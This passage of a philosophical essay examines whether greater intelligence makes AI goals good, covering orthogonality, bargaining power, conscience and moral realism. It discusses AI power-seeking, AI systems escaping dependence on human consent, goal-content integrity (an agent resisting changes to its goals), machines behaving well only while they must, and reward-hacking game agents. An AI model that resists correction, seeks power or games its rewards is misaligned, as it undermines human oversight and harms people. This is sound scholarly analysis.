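Small models trained on the two collections might give 32 and 44 per cent in the dictator game. If large models gave 38 and 40 per cent, greater capability would have narrowed the gap, even though each model learned different customs. If they gave 20 and 50 per cent, capability would only have made each model better at learning the customs in its own text, much as children from different societies become less alike as they grow up. Letting each model reason for longer before it answers would test whether reflection has a separate effect.

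A cheaper version would start from existing pretrained models of several sizes and train copies of each to follow opposite rules about sharing. Researchers would then check whether the larger copies converge again in situations the rules don't mention. But all the copies would have learned from the same human text, which could explain any convergence.

The full experiment would be hard to do well. Moral opinions appear throughout history, law and fiction, and removing them might also remove much of what a model needs to understand people. Nobody could write enough replacement text by hand. A language model could write it, but that model's values might end up in both collections and make the two groups of models agree.

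## What the evidence implies for the orthogonality thesis

People use "orthogonality thesis" for two claims. The possibility claim is that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The likelihood claim is that intelligence does not by itself make good goals likely. Bostrom and Armstrong argued mainly for the possibility claim, but forecasting how capable machines will behave requires knowing whether the likelihood claim is true.

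### Possible minds and likely minds

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at reaching goals, and argues that it can serve almost any goal. A route planner can find the fastest way to a hospital or to a bank the driver intends to rob, and a better planner is better at both. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long.

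One objection to the thesis is that an intelligent agent would discover what is right and then want to do it. David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent's other desires might be strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or the agent might plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This preference may be irrational, but the man could still be very good at acting on it, for example by moving his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

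Armstrong concedes that the thesis is literally false, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are too complicated for any agent to use. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any other goal. One of his arguments uses an oracle, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions. Someone could connect it to a much less intelligent machine built to maximize paperclips. The weaker machine would use the oracle to find which of its options leads to the most paperclips, and then choose that one. The combined system would pursue paperclips with the oracle's full intelligence. So anyone who thinks that every superintelligent system must be moral has to believe that nobody could build an oracle.

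The argument from oracles is better than an appeal to imagination. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a forum post, objects that we can't learn much from being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser. But to resist the argument from oracles, an opponent has to claim that a machine can't predict the world accurately unless it also cares about the right things, which is rather implausible.

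No finding about human societies could refute the possibility claim. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among all the minds that could exist. Even if every trading society had settled on equal splits, we would have learned only about human minds.

Evidence about humans could bear only indirectly on the likelihood claim. Suppose developers use the same method to build 500 weak systems and 500 strong ones. If 300 of each have good goals, intelligence made no difference. If 300 of the weak systems and 450 of the strong ones have good goals, and the groups differ in no other way, that is strong evidence against the likelihood claim. The possibility claim would still hold even if 499 of the strong systems had good goals, because the remaining one would show that a highly intelligent system can lack them.

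*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another forum post, criticizes switching from the possibility claim to a claim about what is likely, because this exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. That switch would be a mistake. Even the likelihood claim doesn't imply that bad goals are likely, only that good goals need a source other than intelligence, such as careful training.

Dung suggests in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a critic of orthogonality would have to show that an agent can't have, or can't learn, certain abilities unless it has particular goals. Current training methods give some reason to doubt that abilities depend on goals in this way. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and developers can choose almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of playing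 the game as intended. But Dung leaves open whether developers could also use almost any reward to train a system that handles a wide range of real-world tasks.

According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton suspects that an agent couldn't easily learn to respond to the other features of a situation without also learning to respond to its moral features, because the two kinds of learning may depend on each other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related argument that evolved intelligence always comes with values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The paper calls stories about paperclip maximisers highly unrealistic. If these arguments are right, developers may not be able to give every mind whatever goal they like. Neither argument shows that the resulting goals would be good, since what an organism learns in order to survive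 can harm others, as when a fox learns to hunt hens.

### The argument from human societies

Human history might seem to offer a more direct reason to expect good goals:

1. As human societies grow more complex, they adopt fairer norms.
2. They do so because fair norms help strangers to trade and cooperate.
3. Advanced AI systems will face the same pressures.
4. So advanced AI systems will adopt fair norms too.

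More complex societies converge on the same moral norms only in a narrow sense. People in more market-integrated societies make higher offers to anonymous partners in economic games, but countries' values have diverged on many questions since 1981. By analogy, we might expect AI systems to deal honestly with strangers, but not necessarily to agree on anything else. Markets also seem to do little for third parties harmed by a trade.

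The explanation in the second premise is partly right. In Ethiopia, only markets where sellers could easily cheat buyers seemed to make people more cooperative. However, a norm can also spread because it suits whoever is strongest. Cofnas (2020), in his Oxford doctoral thesis *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that the balance of power between competing factions largely determines which norms prevail in a society. If he is right, fair norms spread partly because the people who would gain from them can insist on them, and usefulness alone would not be enough.

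This makes the third premise the weakest. People are roughly equal in power, need one another, and share an evolved capacity to learn and follow norms. An advanced AI system might lack all of these.

### When the weaker side cannot refuse

A standard model of bargaining, due to the mathematician John Nash, shows why power matters. Two players can share $100 if they agree on how to divide it. Each has a fallback, which is the amount that player would get without a deal. If both care only about money, each receives

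own fallback + (100 − both fallbacks)/2.

If neither player can get anything alone, they split the $100 equally. If the stronger player could get $60 alone and the weaker one nothing, they split it 80–20. If the stronger player could get $90 alone, the split is 95–5, and if it could get the full $100, the weaker player gets nothing. Greater capability therefore tends to make the split less equal, because an agent that can do more alone needs a deal less.

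The ultimatum and dictator games differ in a similar way, since only the ultimatum game lets the weaker side refuse. In the second round of Henrich's project, people who had given little or nothing as dictators offered much more when the other player could refuse, so how fairly they treated the other player depended on that player's power.

People can currently withhold a lot from AI systems, including electricity, computer chips and permission to run. A system that needs these things has a reason to treat people well, whatever its final goal. That reason weakens if the system can get them without human consent.

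Researchers disagree about whether AI systems would try to reach that position. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will seek some of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough to support the usual argument that AI will seek power over humanity. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney finds some truth in the idea but doubts that it will predict much in general, though he thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Those agents also have the least need to bargain.

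The same pressures might still operate among AI systems of similar strength. Armstrong says it would generally be in any agent's interest to be able to cooperate with others of similar ability. A group of AI systems might develop strict rules for dealing honestly with one another but apply none of them to people, much as slave traders could deal honestly with fellow merchants.

### Where conscience comes from

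The dictator game also provides the best evidence against this pessimism. Recipients cannot refuse what they are offered, yet dictators in every population gave away at least a quarter of the money on average, which suggests that many people have internalised a norm of sharing.

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, gives a larger example. Gandhi's non-violent protests helped to end British rule in India, whereas Genghis Khan would most likely have had such a protester killed. Huemer argues that the British still had the power to defend their empire but, unlike earlier conquerors, had a conscience. This probably overstates the role of conscience, since Britain came out of the Second World War deeply in debt. Concern for animal welfare is a better example because it has grown in many countries even though animals can't protest or bargain.

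So people with power do sometimes restrain themselves, but whether a machine would do the same depends on what produced the restraint. Cofnas builds on the work of the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who thinks that coalitions of the majority in early human bands imposed rules on everyone, including would-be tyrants. Over many generations, this favoured people with a conscience, because no individual could safely defy the rest. Any theory about the distant past is uncertain, but if this one is right, rough equality of power came before self-restraint, and we can't expect a machine to develop a conscience just because it is intelligent or trades with others.

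A machine could acquire internalised norms in other ways. It might learn them from human text, or its developers might train it to hold them. It might also adopt promise-keeping as a final goal to win trust, as Bostrom suggests, but only if it needs that trust and others can verify that its goals have changed.

Outside pressure can also push an agent towards goals that have nothing to do with fairness. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximiser that meets a stronger AI that cares about ecosystems. The stronger AI, which can read the maximiser's code, offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser rewrites its own goal to preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. The maximiser agrees because this leads to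 more paperclips, so its new goal depends entirely on what the stronger AI wants.

An agent generally has a reason to protect its final goals from change, because it will achieve less of what it now wants if it later wants something else. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. People usually cite it as a danger, but it would also help a machine that had internalised fairness to stay fair as it grew more powerful. The hard part would be instilling the norm and distinguishing a machine that holds it from one that behaves well only while it has to.

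### Morality as a rational bargain

Some philosophers think that morality consists of the rules rational agents would agree to for their mutual benefit. On this view, a machine wouldn't need sympathy to be moral, because good judgement about its own interests would be enough. David Gauthier developed the idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that a rational agent would become the kind of agent that keeps fair agreements even when it could gain by breaking one, because others can partly tell what kind of agent they are dealing with.

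The two traders described earlier each gain 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gains 5. Suppose a trader's partners are honest unless they detect that the trader is a cheat, in which case they cheat too. An honest trader then always gains 3. If p is the chance of detection, a cheat gains 5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p, or 5 − 4p, on average. A trader therefore does better with an honest character when p is greater than one half, even if the traders never meet again. This incentive to be honest might be especially strong among machines if they could inspect one another's code, but especially weak if they were good at hiding their intentions.

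Like Nash's model, this kind of bargain protects only those who have something to offer or withhold. Gauthier accepted that it leaves out animals. In 1751 Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to retaliate if we mistreated them. He thought we would owe them kindness but not justice. If machines became far more powerful than people, we would be in those creatures' position.

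T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism avoids this problem. He thinks an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, so even people with no bargaining power have a claim to fair treatment. But his theory applies to agents who already want to be able to justify themselves to others, and it gives no reason to expect that a machine would want this.

### Moral truth as the cause of progress

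Huemer sees the end of empire as part of a much wider change. He says that societies around the world have become more liberal over the past few centuries, meaning more inclined to treat people as equals, respect their dignity and oppose needless violence. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 to about 3 a year per 100,000 people since 1300. Every country has abolished slavery, and about half are now democracies. Attitudes to torture, war and votes for women have also become more liberal.

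Huemer thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are true and people are gradually discovering this. Genes can't explain the change, because it happened too quickly. Culture doesn't explain much either, because we would still need to know why so many cultures changed in the same direction. If each reform had a separate cause, their shared direction would be a remarkable coincidence. Scientific beliefs have converged in a similar way. Peoples once had incompatible stories about the origin of the Earth, but astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela now agree on how it formed. If Huemer is right, a machine that reasoned better than people might discover moral truths more quickly.

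*A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas, 2019) offers an explanation of the same change that doesn't appeal to moral truth. Slaves, women and colonised peoples all had an obvious interest in better treatment, and each group demanded it when it could. This removes much of the coincidence, because every case had the same cause, people resisting abuse. It also explains the slow pace, since a ruler with an army is harder to overthrow than the leader of a small band. As societies then became richer and less violent, people found cruelty more shocking and empathised with others more easily. Cofnas argues that neither self-interest nor empathy is a guide to objective moral truth. He concludes that the spread of liberal values isn't evidence for moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, though he doesn't think this refutes it.

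Hopster (2019) also argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that the history fits better with there being no objective moral truths. According to Cofnas, Hopster thinks that people adopt common values as they join a global culture, and that this culture is now liberal partly by accident.

Cofnas's explanation seems simpler, at least for groups that could fight for their own rights, because it needs only motives that everyone agrees people have. It fits concern for animals less well, because there his explanation would have to rely on empathy alone. That concern could also be an example of reason extending sympathy, as Singer believes. The World Values Survey is also a problem for Huemer, because some of the widest recent divergence has been over tolerance. He could fairly reply that he predicts convergence over centuries, not decades.

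These explanations have very different implications for AI. If liberal values spread because the people who benefited from them could demand them, a powerful machine would be more like the rulers who faced those demands than the people who made them. If the values spread through empathy, the machine would need empathy to adopt them in the same way. Intelligence itself plays a leading role only if the values spread because people discovered moral truths, and even then the machine would have to care about the truths it discovered.

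### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Kant held that more rational beings have both better moral insight and stronger motivation to act on it. According to Häggström, this would make a superintelligent machine moral only if there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it compels such an agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out.

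Surveys show roughly how many philosophers accept two of these conditions. Dung reports that, in 2020, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is necessarily motivated to do it, or has a reason to. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists believe that the motivation can be outweighed, or that it appears only in psychologically normal people.

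Even strong internalism may not rule out a dangerous machine that gives good moral answers. According to Dung, internalists don't usually deny that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice but feel no inclination to follow it. They say that such a professor isn't making sincere moral judgements and is only using the words. In the same way, if a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't really meant what it said.

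A stronger kind of realism would threaten the orthogonality thesis. *The domain of orthogonality*, a forum post, argues that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, many combinations of goals and intelligence are impossible, contrary to what Bostrom says. This seems right if people discover moral truths with the same ability that they use in mathematics. Bostrom's brilliant planner with no grasp of moral facts would then be hard to build, because the ability it lacks would be part of its intelligence. But evidence from humans gives little support to the idea that grasping moral truths motivates people. Professors of ethics condemned eating meat more often than their colleagues did, yet ate it about as often.

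A machine that acted on moral truth might not be safe for people either. Bostrom has considered the possibility that only pleasure matters. If so, a perfectly moral machine might replace people with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

### Does the argument for AI risk use two meanings of "intelligence"?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that orthogonality is true of instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at pursuing a given goal. They deny that it can support the usual argument that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

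Müller and Cannon object that only a machine with general intelligence would escape human control, and that general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. A chess program poses no threat, however well it plays, because it considers nothing beyond the board. A more advanced program that realised it could win by killing its opponent would have learned to take a wider view of its situation, and Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also question whether winning is a worthwhile goal. People ask such questions and sometimes change their goals because of them.

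Häggström replies that a machine could ask the question and answer it by the standards it already has. A paperclip maximiser that wondered whether to switch to caring about ecosystems would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and would nearly always keep its original goal. Dung likewise points out that being able to revise a goal is different from having a motive to do so. One of Müller and Cannon's own examples illustrates the difference. A general who gives up a battle to win the war takes a wider view than her soldiers do, but she still wants to win.

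This reply rebuts the charge that the risk argument is invalid, but it assumes a machine with a definite final goal. Häggström admits that his defence is slightly circular here, because stable final goals are part of the theory he is defending. He thinks people revise their goals partly because they are unclear about what they want. Today's language models may be more like people in this respect, since their stated preferences are often inconsistent. A machine like that might well change its goals on reflection.

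Even so, reflection need not lead different machines to the same goals. Armstrong asks why, if a machine's goals drift away from what its designers intended, we should expect them to drift towards a few common goals rather than scatter more widely. In a picture that Häggström credits to him, a machine's goals follow a path as it reflects, and the question is how many end points there are. Orthogonality suggests that almost any goal could be an end point, while the strongest kind of moral realism suggests that there is only one. If there are a few dozen, intelligence would limit the possible outcomes but not ensure a good one, because the goals that developers give a machine at the start would determine which one it reaches.

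### Why intelligent machines seem good

People tend to expect intelligent machines to have good motives, even when no one has given them an argument for it. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine experiments with 3,895 participants in total. In one, 362 people in Britain read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Both began with very low intelligence, which a scientific breakthrough then raised to a superhuman level. The researchers told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

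Participants rated Tom or OmegaAI on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after the increase in intelligence. They reasonably expected greater intelligence to improve moral understanding, by about 2.5 points in both cases. But they also expected it to strengthen the motivation to avoid harm, help others and be fair, by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Trust in OmegaAI rose by about 2 points, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

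The starting point may explain part of this, because it is hard to see how a machine with very low intelligence could be motivated to do anything. Myers and Everett also asked another group directly, and those people expected greater intelligence to make an AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. People have some basis in experience for linking intelligence with morality, since more capable models do tend to match human moral judgements better. But Myers and Everett attribute this largely to the training developers give the models. Someone who credits intelligence instead would probably trust a capable model that had never had such training.

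These experiments suggest that people may accept arguments for convergence too easily because the conclusion matches what they already expect. The experiments can't show that any of these arguments is wrong, but they are a reason to ask exactly where a capable machine would get the motive to be good.
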